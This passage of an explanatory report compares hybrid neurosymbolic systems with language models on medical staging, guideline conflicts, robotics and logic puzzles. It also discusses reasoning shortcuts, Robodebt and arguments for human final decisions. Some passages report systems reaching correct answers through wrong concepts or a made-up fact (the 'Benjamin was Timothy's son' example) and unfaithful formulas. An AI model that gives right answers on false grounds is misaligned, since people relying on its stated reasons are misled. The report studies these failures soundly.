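LungCURE is closer to a doctor's work. It contains 1,000 real lung cancer cases, each in Chinese and English, with the plan that the treating clinician wrote. MedDEx determined the exact stage of the cancer in only 18% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the language. That was still the best result in every setting, and the models alone were right in only 0.1% to 3.4% of cases.

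An exact stage requires the right codes for the tumour (T), the lymph nodes (N) and distant spread (M). With the model Qwen2.5-7B and English records, MedDEx got T right in 52% of cases, N in 71% and M in 67%. It got all three right in 26.9% of cases, compared with the roughly 25% (0.52 × 0.71 × 0.67) expected if errors in the three codes were independent.

When the systems had to produce a treatment plan from the record, MedDEx's agreement with the clinician ranged from 41.7 to 60.5 out of 100. It scored highest in five of the six combinations of model and language. The exception was Qwen3-8B with Chinese records, where a rival system, LCAgent, scored 57.4 and MedDEx scored 53.9, barely above the model alone at 53.4.

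LCAgent is also a hybrid, because it uses rules to decide which part of the guideline applies. With Llama-3.1-8B and English records, it scored 31.1, while the same model without rules scored 43.1. So adding rules to a language model can make its recommendations worse.

A language model graded these plans, which could have biased the scores, so Lu and colleagues also compared the drug names in each plan with those in the clinician's plan, without using a language model. MedDEx still scored highest, with 52.8 against 42.3 for the best alternative. The clinician's plan is a reasonable standard, but clinicians can be wrong, and nobody independently reviewed these plans.

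### What produces the gain in MedDEx

Lu and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. They used Qwen2.5-7B and English records, and supplied the correct stage so that staging errors could not affect the treatment plans.

The full system scored 65.5 for agreement with the clinician. When the language model, instead of the rules, chose which of nine guideline scenarios applied, the score fell to 60.8. When the model received the text of all nine scenarios, the score was 49.8. Most of the benefit of choosing a scenario therefore came from giving the model a short, relevant text, though the rules chose that text somewhat better than the model did.

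In another experiment, the system produced a plan from the patient's record, with the facts expressed either as free text or as fixed values. Using fixed values raised the score by about 9 points. Calculating the stage by rule instead of leaving it to the model added only about 2 points.

An executor did badly when its inputs were poor, even though its rules had not changed. It chose the same scenario as the clinician in 67.0% of cases when it had the full set of inputs, but in 24.7% when it had a free-text description and the language model's own guess at the stage.

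A designer might hope to get the same benefit more cheaply by writing the rules into the prompt. To test this, Lu and colleagues gave a language model the same structured facts and correct stage as the executor, and varied the instructions:

| How the scenario was chosen | Exact match with the clinician's scenario |
|---|---|
| Model, with a list of scenarios | 38.3% |
| Model, with the entry rules word for word | 59.5% |
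| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% |
| The same, with nine worked examples as well | 35.4% |
| Rule executor | 79.9% |

Even when given the rules, the model applied them less reliably than the executor. The gap was widest for patients whose cancer had spread, who can meet several entry conditions at once. The executor matched the clinician in 86.8% of those cases, compared with 52.1% for the model at its best. But the model's mistakes were often close to correct. When it reasoned step by step, it chose a scenario from the right broad group in 94.2% of cases, as often as the executor.

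Using the language model in more elaborate ways didn't consistently help either. On MEGA-CDP with Qwen3-8B, MedAgents, which simulates a team of specialists, scored 77.2, while a single call to the same model scored 83.2. MedAgents took 20.5 model calls and 211 seconds per case, compared with 2.3 calls and 15 seconds for MedDEx.

These results apply to small models. Lu and colleagues used two much stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to draft the rule code, but did not test either against MedDEx. A model that can turn a guideline into working code may also follow the guideline better than an 8-billion-parameter model. The gain of almost 13 points on MEGA-CDP is therefore good evidence that MedDEx would help a hospital that runs a small model on its own computers, but much weaker evidence that it would help one with access to the strongest models.

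### Finding conflicts between guidelines

Xie and Du compared their conflict-finding pipeline with larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-5. These models received the recommendations as text and had to identify the relationship between them without a solver.

The main measure, F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported conflicts that are real, and recall is the share of real conflicts that the system reports. If P is precision and R is recall, then

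F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The formula gives a low score when either precision or recall is low, so a system can't do well by reporting only the few conflicts it is most sure of. GPT-5 had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.186, which gives (2 × 0.75 × 0.186) / 0.936 = 0.298. A plain average of the two would have been 0.468.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.727 | 0.082 | 0.148 |
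| Qwen-Max | 0.750 | 0.093 | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.500 | 0.144 | 0.224 |
| GPT-5 | 0.750 | 0.186 | 0.298 |
| Hybrid pipeline | 0.826 | 0.898 | 0.861 |

Of the benchmark's 97 conflicting pairs, GPT-5 found about 18 and the pipeline found about 87. The most informative comparison is with DeepSeek-V3.1, which the pipeline uses for its translations. On its own, DeepSeek-V3.1 found about 8.

An expert checked 565 formalised rules and found 80.1% exactly right. The automatic pipeline achieved its F1 score before anyone corrected the translation errors.

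The benchmark probably favours the pipeline. Xie and Du built it from the pipeline's output, and clinical experts then corrected the labels. The experts could remove false conflicts, but they would never have seen a conflict between recommendations that the pipeline had failed to extract. The benchmark also uses the pipeline's broad definition, under which two recommendations conflict if they clash for even one possible patient. A language model that used "conflict" in a more everyday sense would miss many of the labelled conflicts. This may partly explain the models' low recall, since most of the conflicts they did report were real.

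The benchmark also had a different mix of conflicts from the full collection. Local conflicts, where the two rules' conditions merely overlap, made up 94% of conflicts in the collection. Xie and Du included only 20 of these, so that they made up about a fifth of the benchmark's conflicts and the rarer kinds were well represented. The overall F1 score therefore doesn't predict how the pipeline would perform on an ordinary set of guidelines.

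The lead over DeepSeek-V3.1 was much smaller in finding redundant recommendations, which give the same advice to the same or overlapping groups of patients. The pipeline's F1 was 0.729, compared with 0.616 for DeepSeek-V3.1. Redundant recommendations often use similar words, which a language model can recognise without working out the logic, whereas conflicting ones may share little except a drug name.

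Statutes can contradict one another in a similar way. Xie and Du cite a 2025 study of the US tax code by Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz. In the study, language models struggled to find inconsistencies, but a program using a translation into the logic language Prolog found them and gave the same result every time.

### How much depends on the baseline

A hybrid can look very good when compared with a weak model. Wielinga and Heyninck tested their design, in which learned rules take over when a classifier is uncertain, with four kinds of classifier on five datasets of 303 to 704 cases each. They split each dataset at random ten times, using 80% of the cases for training and 20% for testing, and averaged the results.

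The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the classifiers, a neural network and a support vector machine (SVM). An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain from adding the rules. The last column shows the best of the four classifiers without rules.

| Dataset | Rules alone | Neural network | Network with rules | SVM | SVM with rules | Best without rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
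| Heart disease | 74.3 | 80.9 | 80.2 | 63.5 | 71.3* | 80.9 |
| Autism screening | 93.4 | 97.5 | 97.7 | 72.6 | 94.0* | 97.5 |
| Breast cancer | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4* | 95.2 | 95.4 | 96.4 |
| Protein location in *E. coli* | 95.2 | 92.5 | 94.7* | 57.1 | 87.5* | 96.3 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 62.0 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 91.4 | 93.1* | 100.0 |

The biggest gains came where the SVM had performed poorly, such as on autism screening, where its score rose from 72.6% to 94.0%. Wielinga and Heyninck mostly left the classifiers at their default settings, so better tuning might have produced some of the same improvement.

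Adding the rules significantly improved the neural network on two datasets, but on both, the rules alone did at least as well as the combination. The gain on breast cancer was only 0.9 percentage points, or about one patient in a test set of 114. A third classifier, a random forest, became significantly worse on two datasets when the rules overruled its correct answers. The fourth, which classifies a case by its nearest neighbours in the data, did not change.

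No hybrid significantly outperformed the best ordinary classifier on any of the five datasets. A hospital that cared only about accuracy could have used the best classifier without the rules. The rules still provide an explanation, which may justify using them if the loss of accuracy is small.

A robotics experiment shows how a weak neural model can make a much larger gain harder to interpret. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared a hybrid with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. The task was a simulated version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A robot arm had to move a stack of blocks to another platform, one at a time, without placing a larger block on a smaller one.

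The hybrid uses a symbolic planner to work out the order of the moves and neural networks to carry them out. The hybrid solved the three-block puzzle in 95% of attempts, against 34% for the neural model. With four blocks, which neither system had been trained on, the hybrid succeeded in 78% of attempts and the neural model in none. Training the hybrid took 34 minutes, while training the neural model took more than a day and a half and used about 80 times as much energy.

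The neural model may have failed for reasons other than poor planning. Duggan and colleagues also tested a version that received a perfect plan, one step at a time, and it never finished the three-block puzzle. They attribute most of the failures to clumsy execution, such as missing a block when trying to grasp it.

A difference in grasping and placing blocks could account for most of the gap between the hybrid and the neural model on the three-block puzzle, which takes seven moves. The neural model completed a single move in 87% of attempts, so if each move were independent, it would complete all seven in 0.87⁷, or 38%, of attempts. The same calculation for the hybrid, which completed a single move in 99% of attempts, gives 93%. These rough estimates are close to the measured 34% and 95%, although the neural model's failures were concentrated early in the puzzle.

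Planning mattered more with four blocks. By the same calculation, the neural model should have finished the 15 moves in 12% of attempts, but it never did. It appeared to repeat the movements for the three-block puzzle. Even with four blocks, the version with a perfect plan did no better.

The two systems also received different information. The neural model learned from 300 demonstrations of the puzzle or parts of it, while the hybrid needed only 50 demonstrations of simple stacking. But the hybrid's data included labels showing which stacking steps could follow which, whereas the neural model had to infer this from the demonstrations.

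In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Gary Marcus cites the experiment as support for hybrids, which he has long advocated. He notes that this hybrid was built for one purpose and calls the general approach a starting point rather than a cure-all.

Better training can also improve a purely neural robot. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) describes a way to train vision-language-action models by trial and error, and reports that one model's success rate rose from 17.3% to 97.6% on LIBERO-Long, a set of long tasks. The hybrid's 95% came from different tasks, so the two results can't be compared directly, but the improvement shows that one neural model's low score is weak evidence of what neural models in general can learn.

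### Does the advantage survive stronger models?

The clearest evidence that it can disappear comes from software verification, which aims to prove that a program behaves as it should. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) describes a system whose first stage left 323 problems undecided. Fixed rules then generated candidate statements that might complete a proof. The rules settled 75 of the problems, and a language model worked on the rest.

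The benefit of the rules depended heavily on which language model came after them:

| Language model | Extra problems solved because of the rules |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 |

With Llama-3.1-8B, the rules solved 75 problems, but the model itself solved 39 fewer because it worked only on the harder ones left over. The net gain was 36. GPT-OSS-120B gained nothing because it came up with the same provable statements without help. It solved 314 of the 323 problems, while Llama-3.1-8B solved 229.

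The zero applies only to the rules that suggest statements, so it doesn't show that the system could do without a proof checker. A strong model may replace the part of a hybrid that comes up with ideas long before anyone would trust it to certify them.

Planning also improved sharply with stronger models. Duggan and colleagues tested three models that can process images on a block puzzle, giving them the rules and pictures of the starting blocks and the goal. The two small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, produced no valid plan in 50 attempts. GPT-5 produced a perfect plan 84% of the time and an invalid one the other 16%. That error rate is still high for a puzzle that a conventional planning program solves reliably, and GPT-5 took about a minute per plan.

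Other results suggest that size alone does not always make up for missing rules. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) tested open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters on simulated household tasks. A symbolic component limited them to actions that were possible in the current situation. They substantially outperformed larger models that chose actions directly, and generated less text. GPT-5's low recall on guideline conflicts also suggests this, though the benchmark probably exaggerates the difference. OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra.

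Hybrids don't always outperform a language model alone, even on logic puzzles, which should suit a solver particularly well. *SymbolLKG* (2026) compares three methods on five sets of puzzles. One is chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning step by step. The other two are hybrids, Logic-LM (2023) and the new SymbolLKG. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

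| Puzzle set | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | SymbolLKG |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 70.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 |
| AR-LSAT | 35.1 | 43.0 | 57.9 |
| Logical Deduction | 75.3 | 87.6 | 90.8 |
| ProntoQA | 98.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| ProofWriter | 68.1 | 79.7 | 73.6 |
| Average | 69.6 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

Both hybrids have a higher average than chain of thought. On ProntoQA, though, the language model alone was almost perfect, and Logic-LM was more than 15 points worse. Logic-LM has to translate each puzzle before its solver can work on it, so it can fail on a puzzle that the language model would have answered correctly. SymbolLKG solved every ProntoQA puzzle, helped by a loop that returns the solver's error messages to the language model, which gets up to three attempts to write a formula that runs.

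The choice of solver also affects the translation. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) cites a controlled comparison from 2024 in which the share of usable translations varied substantially between three symbolic tools, and accuracy varied with it. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026) notes that solvers often reach no conclusion because the problem leaves an obvious assumption unstated. For example, a solver given only the fact that a patient takes warfarin can't conclude that she takes a blood thinner until someone adds that warfarin is one. A language model would normally fill that gap without comment.

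These puzzle results are weak evidence about the reasoning models of 2026. Chain-of-thought prompting is an old technique, and newer models learn to reason at length during training. They can often write and run programs too, so it is harder to define a neural model "alone".

### When the language model uses the solver itself

In the pipelines built by Xie and Du and by Lu and colleagues, engineers decide in advance when the symbolic part runs. A language model can also learn when to call a symbolic solver. It is a hybrid whenever it calls one, although its users may think of it as an ordinary chatbot.

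*SAT-RL* (2026) describes training a model in this way. The researchers rewarded Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, for answering logic problems correctly and for writing formulas that matched the problem's meaning. On problems like those it was trained on, the model answered 97.2% correctly, and 94.0% of its formulas were logically equivalent to the correct ones. It also did better than the untrained models on other kinds of problem.

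Without the reward for matching formulas, accuracy fell only to 91.2%, but the share of equivalent formulas dropped to 80.6%. On average, then, at least one problem in ten had a correct answer based on a formula that did not match the problem. A physician who relied on the formula as the reason for the answer would have been misled much more often than one would expect from the small drop in accuracy.

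A language model can also write a solver once, and that solver can then handle every later case. *ReaComp* (2026) tests this on problems where a system has to work out a program from examples of what it does. The researchers used records of a language model's reasoning to build symbolic solvers, which then ran without further calls to the model. On hard tasks the solvers matched or outperformed the strongest language models, especially where a solution needed a long series of dependent steps. The language models did better on some of the remaining tasks, and the best results came from using both.

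This is close to how Lu and colleagues produced MedDEx's rules. A stronger model may therefore improve a hybrid rather than make it unnecessary, because people can inspect and test the rules before any patient depends on them.

However, testing such rules only by their answers can be misleading. On real linguistic data, *ReaComp*'s solvers reached about 70% accuracy when any program that fitted the examples counted, but only about 30% when the program also had to be compact. Many of the programs fitted the examples without capturing the general pattern behind them.

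## Which errors do the rules leave in place?

A derivation is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Unlike a language model, a correctly built rule executor or solver always produces valid derivations. But a valid derivation can still start from a false premise.

Suppose a hospital's program has the rule "give amoxicillin for this infection unless the patient is allergic to penicillin." A language model reads the patient's record and misses the allergy, so the program recommends amoxicillin. The program applied its rule correctly, but the patient could have a dangerous reaction. The result would be the same if the model had found the allergy but whoever wrote the rule had forgotten the exception.

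Errors in the facts also accumulate, as they did in MedDEx's staging. If a recommendation depends on ten facts and the language model gets each one right 95% of the time, all ten are right in about 60% of cases (0.95¹⁰), assuming the errors are independent.

Even correct facts and rules may not settle what to do, as with the patient whose kidney disease called for a drug that low blood pressure ruled out.

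### Concepts with the wrong meaning

A missed allergy is a reading error that someone can find by comparing the extracted facts with the record. Other hybrid systems learn their concepts only from final answers, as DeepProbLog learned digits from their sums, so they can make a less obvious error.

In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), Marconato, Morettin and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a case where a hybrid system predicts accurately and follows its rules but attaches the wrong meaning to the concepts in those rules. The term comes from *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), a study of systems that learn one task after another.

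The standard example is a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light." A neural network identifies which of the two are in the camera image, and a program applies the rule. The training images are labeled with the correct action, "stop" or "go", but not with the pedestrians or lights they contain. The network could therefore learn to output "red light" whenever either one is present.

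*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) then describes a hypothetical autonomous ambulance that reuses this network. In an emergency, the ambulance is allowed to pass a red light if no pedestrians are on the road.

| On the road | Network reports | Car's action | Ambulance's action in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Go (correct) | Go (correct) |
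| Red light | Red light | Stop (correct) | Go (correct) |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop (correct) | Go (wrong) |
| Both | Red light | Stop (correct) | Go (wrong) |

The car acts correctly in every situation, so no test of its actions would reveal the problem. The new rule is sensible too, and the program applies it correctly, but the ambulance drives at the pedestrian.

The shortcut causes trouble even before anyone changes the rules. When the car stops for a pedestrian, it gives a red light as the reason. An engineer might also prove that the car always stops when the concept "pedestrian" is true. The proof would be valid, but it would offer little protection if the network never reports a pedestrian.

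### How many shortcuts the rules allow

The 2023 paper gives a way to count the possible shortcuts. Let g be the true combination of concepts in a scene, α(g) the combination that the network reports, and β the rule that turns concepts into an action. Then

number of shortcuts = (number of maps α for which β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1

The formula subtracts 1 because one of the maps is correct. With two concepts, the car can meet four combinations. An empty road has to produce "go", so the network must report it correctly. Each of the other three combinations has to produce "stop", which it does if the network reports any of those three. This gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps, of which 26 are shortcuts.

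Training the network on the car's and the ambulance's tasks together rules out most of the shortcuts. A red light alone means "stop" for the car and "go" for the ambulance, so the network has to identify it correctly. When a pedestrian is present, both vehicles must stop whatever the light, so the network can still be wrong about the light. Two combinations include a pedestrian, one with a red light and one without, and the network can read the light either way in each. This leaves 2 × 2 = 4 maps, of which 3 are shortcuts. These are harmless under the two existing rules, but a third rule could make them matter.

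More data of the same kind would not help, because the count already assumes that the training images cover all four combinations. Marconato and colleagues confirmed this with handwritten digits. They gave three kinds of hybrid system every possible pair of digits and kept only the models that predicted the sums almost perfectly. Between 83% and 100% of these models had learned a shortcut. None learned one when the researchers made each network process the two digits separately.

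Separate processing was not enough when the training data had gaps. In another experiment, the researchers trained on only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, each made up of two even or two odd digits. One system scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits.

A network will not necessarily learn every shortcut that the rules allow. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, trained networks on arithmetic tasks and found 94 cases in which the answer was right but the digits were wrong. All of them involved a product of zero, where the rule allows the most confusion because multiplications such as 0 × 3 and 0 × 8 give the same answer. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved like zero, the errors shifted to products involving 7. One version of the analysis had flagged twelve other answers as ambiguous, but none of them produced a shortcut.

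### Remedies for shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts as well as the actions. The 2023 paper tested this on real driving scenes with four possible actions and 21 concepts. The table shows DeepProbLog's F1 scores out of 100.

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With a penalty for relying on few concept values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
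| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Training with concept labels made the concept predictions much better but the action predictions slightly worse, so a developer who looked only at the actions would have preferred a version with worse concept predictions. Not all of the remaining error comes from shortcuts. A network trained on the concept labels alone scored only 60.3 on concepts, and some of the labels were poor. In many scenes where the car could turn left, the annotators had marked the concepts needed to conclude this as absent.

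Labelling also takes a lot of work. To exclude every shortcut, people may have to label every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no concept. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use far fewer labels. Their network converts each image into a list of numbers, averages the lists for each concept's labelled examples to form a prototype, and classifies a new image by its distance from each prototype. With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 4% to 96% on a digit task and from 25% to 94% on a task with coloured shapes.

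These are large gains, but the method works best when images of the same concept form a clear group, which is easier to achieve with digits than with street scenes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report better concepts on the driving task. However, Marconato and colleagues list four remedies that researchers have tried on that task: prototypes, concept labels, a penalty like the one in the table, and a method that works backwards from the correct action to plausible concepts. None of them removed every shortcut.

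A designer could also change the rules, for example by adding that a traffic light is never red and green at once. If the training images include a pedestrian beside a green light, and the network recognises the green light, it would then break a rule by reporting the pedestrian as a red light. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) automates this approach by searching for shortcuts and adding constraints to eliminate them. But some rules can't be changed in this way. If a designer changed the rule for adding two digits, it would no longer be a rule for addition.

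Researchers still disagree about how to analyse shortcuts. Xu argues that the definition of symmetry the 2026 paper uses to group equivalent shortcuts does not fit concepts with different numbers of values, such as colour and size. On one benchmark, the simplest adaptation of that definition left 90.91% of pairs of alternative solutions unexplained, while Xu's own definitions explained all of them. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, report fewer shortcuts when each network output corresponds to exactly one logical statement, but their experiments used variants of the handwritten-digit task.

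When a designer cannot remove a shortcut, the system may still warn about it. One method trains several networks on the same task and encourages them to use different concepts. One network might label pedestrians as red lights, while another might label red lights as pedestrians. The average of their predictions is uncertain about both concepts but confident about green lights, on which the networks agree. Marconato and colleagues say that five to ten networks are enough in practice. Without such a method, hybrid systems tend to be very confident even about concepts they have learned wrongly.

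Systems such as MedDEx face a somewhat different risk, because their language models learned most of their concepts before anyone connected the models to the rules. A model that has processed millions of captioned images has probably learned to distinguish a pedestrian from a traffic light. Marconato and colleagues expect this earlier learning to help, but they also cite evidence that such models misidentify some basic visual concepts. Researchers do not yet know whether these models have reasoning shortcuts of their own.

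### Robodebt and the consistent use of a wrong rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme had a different problem. Its rule was faulty, so correct facts could lead to a wrong result. Robodebt was rule-based automation, not a hybrid system. The government used it between 2015 and 2019 to find people it believed had been overpaid welfare.

The payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often covered a whole year. If the person did not supply payslips or other evidence, the system could spread the income evenly across the fortnights and calculate a debt from the average.

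A simplified example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, claims the benefit for 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income.

Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income, her benefit would have been A$400 a fortnight lower, so the system calculates a debt of 13 × A$400 = A$5,200. She owes nothing. The tax record and the arithmetic are correct, but the rule treats her average income as what she earned in each fortnight.

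Averaging works for people with steady incomes but can fail badly for people with irregular work, who are also likely to need benefits for part of the year. The program's consistency made this worse because it could repeat the error wherever the same circumstances arose, whereas a caseworker who misunderstood the law would have affected only their own cases.

In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way had no valid legal basis. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

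Formalisation can also introduce wrong rules into a hybrid system. An expert judged only 80.1% of the rules in Xie and Du's pipeline exactly right, and a rule executor would apply the others just as consistently.

### Missing and outdated rules

A rule that is correct for the cases its author considered can be wrong for one nobody thought of. MYCIN, for example, accepted amniotic fluid from a male patient, a mistake a person would have noticed without having learned a rule about it.

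The way programs handle exceptions can make such gaps harder to notice. A program like Wielinga and Heyninck's applies an exception only when it can prove one. If low blood pressure is an exception to a rule, and a patient has it but nobody has recorded it, the program applies the rule anyway and can make the same confident recommendation as it would for a patient without low blood pressure.

A solver can't make up for a missing rule either. If nobody had written the rule against giving SGLT2 inhibitors to patients with low blood pressure, Xie and Du's solver would have found no conflict, although the drug would be just as dangerous.

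When rules are missing, a system that gets the facts wrong can score better on final answers than one that gets them right. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) describes an example from a set of questions about family relationships. A language model identified the relationships correctly and passed them to a reasoning program, but the program was limited and produced the wrong answer. A second system, trained only on final answers, made up a claim that Benjamin was Timothy's son, and this led the same kind of program to the right answer.

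Rules also go out of date, as many of MYCIN's did, but a program keeps applying them unchanged. Someone has to follow the medical literature or the law, notice which rules a change affects, and rewrite them.

The work of finding and resolving conflicts can grow faster than the number of rules. A collection of 500 rules, about the size of MYCIN's, contains 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs. The rules in most pairs are unrelated, and a solver can compare them quickly, but people still have to resolve the conflicts it finds. Xie and Du's solver found almost 2,600 conflicts in twelve guidelines.

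There is little good evidence on what it costs to keep the rules current in modern hybrid systems. Kolli (2025), in *Hybrid Neuro-Symbolic Models for Ethical AI in Risk-Sensitive Domains*, argues that developers must update the rules as laws change, but does not measure the cost. AI coding assistants like those that drafted MedDEx's rules may make updates cheaper, but someone would still have to review the code after each new edition of a guideline.

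### When people can inspect and correct the rules

Supporters of symbolic AI can reply that explicit rules at least let people find an error and correct it in one place. Robodebt partly supports this argument. A critic could state its averaging rule in one sentence and show with a few payslips why it was wrong. Removing the rule would have stopped the error in every future case. If a neural model had learned the same error from past decisions, its developers would probably have had to retrain it, which could have changed its behaviour in unrelated cases.

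A rule executor also makes it easier to repair past decisions. If a hospital has kept the facts from each case, it can run the corrected rule on every case and list the patients whose recommendation changes. The list will be accurate only if the recorded facts are accurate.

The reply is strongest when the rules run as a separate program each time the system makes a recommendation, as in MedDEx. It is weaker for Logic Tensor Networks, because editing a rule doesn't change an already trained network. The developers have to retrain the network and check that it has learned the new rule.

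Even in a separate program, correcting one rule may affect others. The order of MedDEx's entry conditions matters, so widening an early one can divert patients from a later branch that was correct for them. The developers need to rerun old cases after each change, including those it was not supposed to affect.

The concepts must also mean what their names suggest. In the ambulance example, the engineers could read every rule and find nothing wrong, because the error was in the network. The network's confusion was harmless at first but became dangerous when they made a sensible change to the rules. Retraining the network for a new rule can also damage concepts it has already learned. In one experiment in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, DeepProbLog learned good concepts on its first task and quickly lost them on the second, because a shortcut gave accurate answers on both tasks.

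Finally, someone who can change the rule has to learn about the error and be willing to act. Robodebt's averaging rule was simple enough for a welfare recipient to understand, and the government still used it for years. People who received debt notices could see that the figures for their fortnightly income were wrong, but they couldn't change the rule.

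## What are the reasons for leaving the final decision to a human?

The most familiar reason for leaving the final decision to a human is that a human can catch mistakes. A caseworker with final authority over each Robodebt notice, for example, could have checked a claimant's payslips and cancelled a false debt before the notice went out. But many people would still want a human to decide even if the machine made fewer mistakes. Some argue that someone has to answer for a decision, or that a person whose future is at stake deserves another person's attention. Others point out that many decisions depend on values as well as facts, or that nobody can yet verify what a learned system will do.

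Some of these arguments require a human decision in every case, while others are consistent with letting the system decide, as long as humans write the rules, hear appeals or can stop it.

### The human may know something the system doesn't

A rule-based program such as MedDEx can use only the facts on its list of conditions. Suppose a patient mentions on his way out that he lives alone, three hours from the hospital, and can't drive. If the list has no entry for this, the program will handle his case as if he lived next door, but his doctor can take it into account and choose a treatment he will be able to complete.

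This argument assumes that the system lacks a relevant fact, and that the human notices it and uses it to make a better decision. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, gives a reason to expect that the system will lack facts. The designers of an autopilot can't plan for every combination of circumstances, and most accidents come from combinations that nobody foresaw. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who failed an automated background check and could not get federal housing assistance. The check had flagged her by mistake, and the mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result.

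The weakest assumption is that the human will make the decision better. A person who sees more than the system may also give weight to things that don't matter. Let p be the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that she corrects, and w the share of correct recommendations that she replaces with wrong ones. Her overrides reduce the number of errors only if

p × c > (1 − p) × w

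Suppose that a human reviewer corrects half of the system's wrong recommendations and wrongly overrides 5% of the correct ones (these are invented numbers). If the system is wrong 10% of the time, then out of 1,000 recommendations she corrects 50 and wrongly overrides 45, which leaves five fewer errors. If the system improves until it is wrong only 2% of the time, she corrects 10 and wrongly overrides 49, and the number of errors rises from 20 to 59. Her review now adds errors, even though her judgement is no worse, because there are fewer wrong recommendations to correct and more correct ones to override.

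Huq reads the evidence as showing that, on tasks either a person or a machine could perform, machine learning will often produce fewer false positives and false negatives than most human decision-makers. He makes an exception for questions about causes, because the tools of 2020 mostly found correlations.

A defender of human judgement can reply that people should override a system only when they have information the system lacks. If the physician in the example did this and wrongly overrode only 0.5% of the correct recommendations, while correcting half of the wrong ones, errors would fall from 20 to about 15.

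But a human who knows a fact the system lacks can often supply it instead of replacing the system's conclusion, as the cardiologist in Fan and colleagues' angina example did by correcting a premise. The knowledge argument therefore supports human input more directly than it supports human final authority. It supports final authority when the system can't represent what the human knows, as with the patient who can't drive.

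### Someone has to answer for the decision

A widely shared slide states the argument from responsibility: "A computer can never be held accountable", so a computer must never make a management decision. The slide reportedly comes from a 1979 internal IBM training course, but nobody has found the original. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) reports that the image seems to have first appeared online in 2017, that the person who posted it later said a flood had destroyed the original, and that IBM's archive could not find a copy. An article on IBM's website, *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), nevertheless opens with the line.

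The slide's conclusion depends on the unstated premise that nobody may make such a decision unless others can hold them accountable. People have challenged both this premise and the stated one.

A commenter on Andy Masley's blog rejects the claim that computers can't be accountable. The commenter argues that we hold people accountable to change bad behaviour or stop the wrongdoer from repeating it, and that developers can do the same with an AI system by retraining it or switching it off.

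This leaves out much of what people want from accountability. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) writes that when we call someone responsible, we may mean that we expect her to explain her intentions and beliefs, or that she rightly attracts reactions such as resentment, blame and gratitude. Retraining a model may protect the next patient, but the patient it has already harmed gets no explanation and has no one to blame.

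The unstated premise is easier to attack, because people are already held responsible for machines without approving everything the machines do. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the ordinary way is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Similarly, an owner learns from the operating manual what a machine will do, which gives him control over it. By using the machine as the manual describes, he accepts responsibility for the results.

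Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement. In his view, a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. He imagines a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The building's manager gave no instruction that caused the delay. The manufacturer can say that nobody could have predicted this mistake, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

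A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm but nobody had enough control over its behaviour to be fairly blamed. Matthias thinks this is less of a problem with expert systems, since people can inspect and correct their rules. Hybrid systems fall somewhere between expert systems and neural networks. With MedDEx, investigators could trace a faulty rule to the people who approved it, but they probably couldn't explain why the language model had misread a record.

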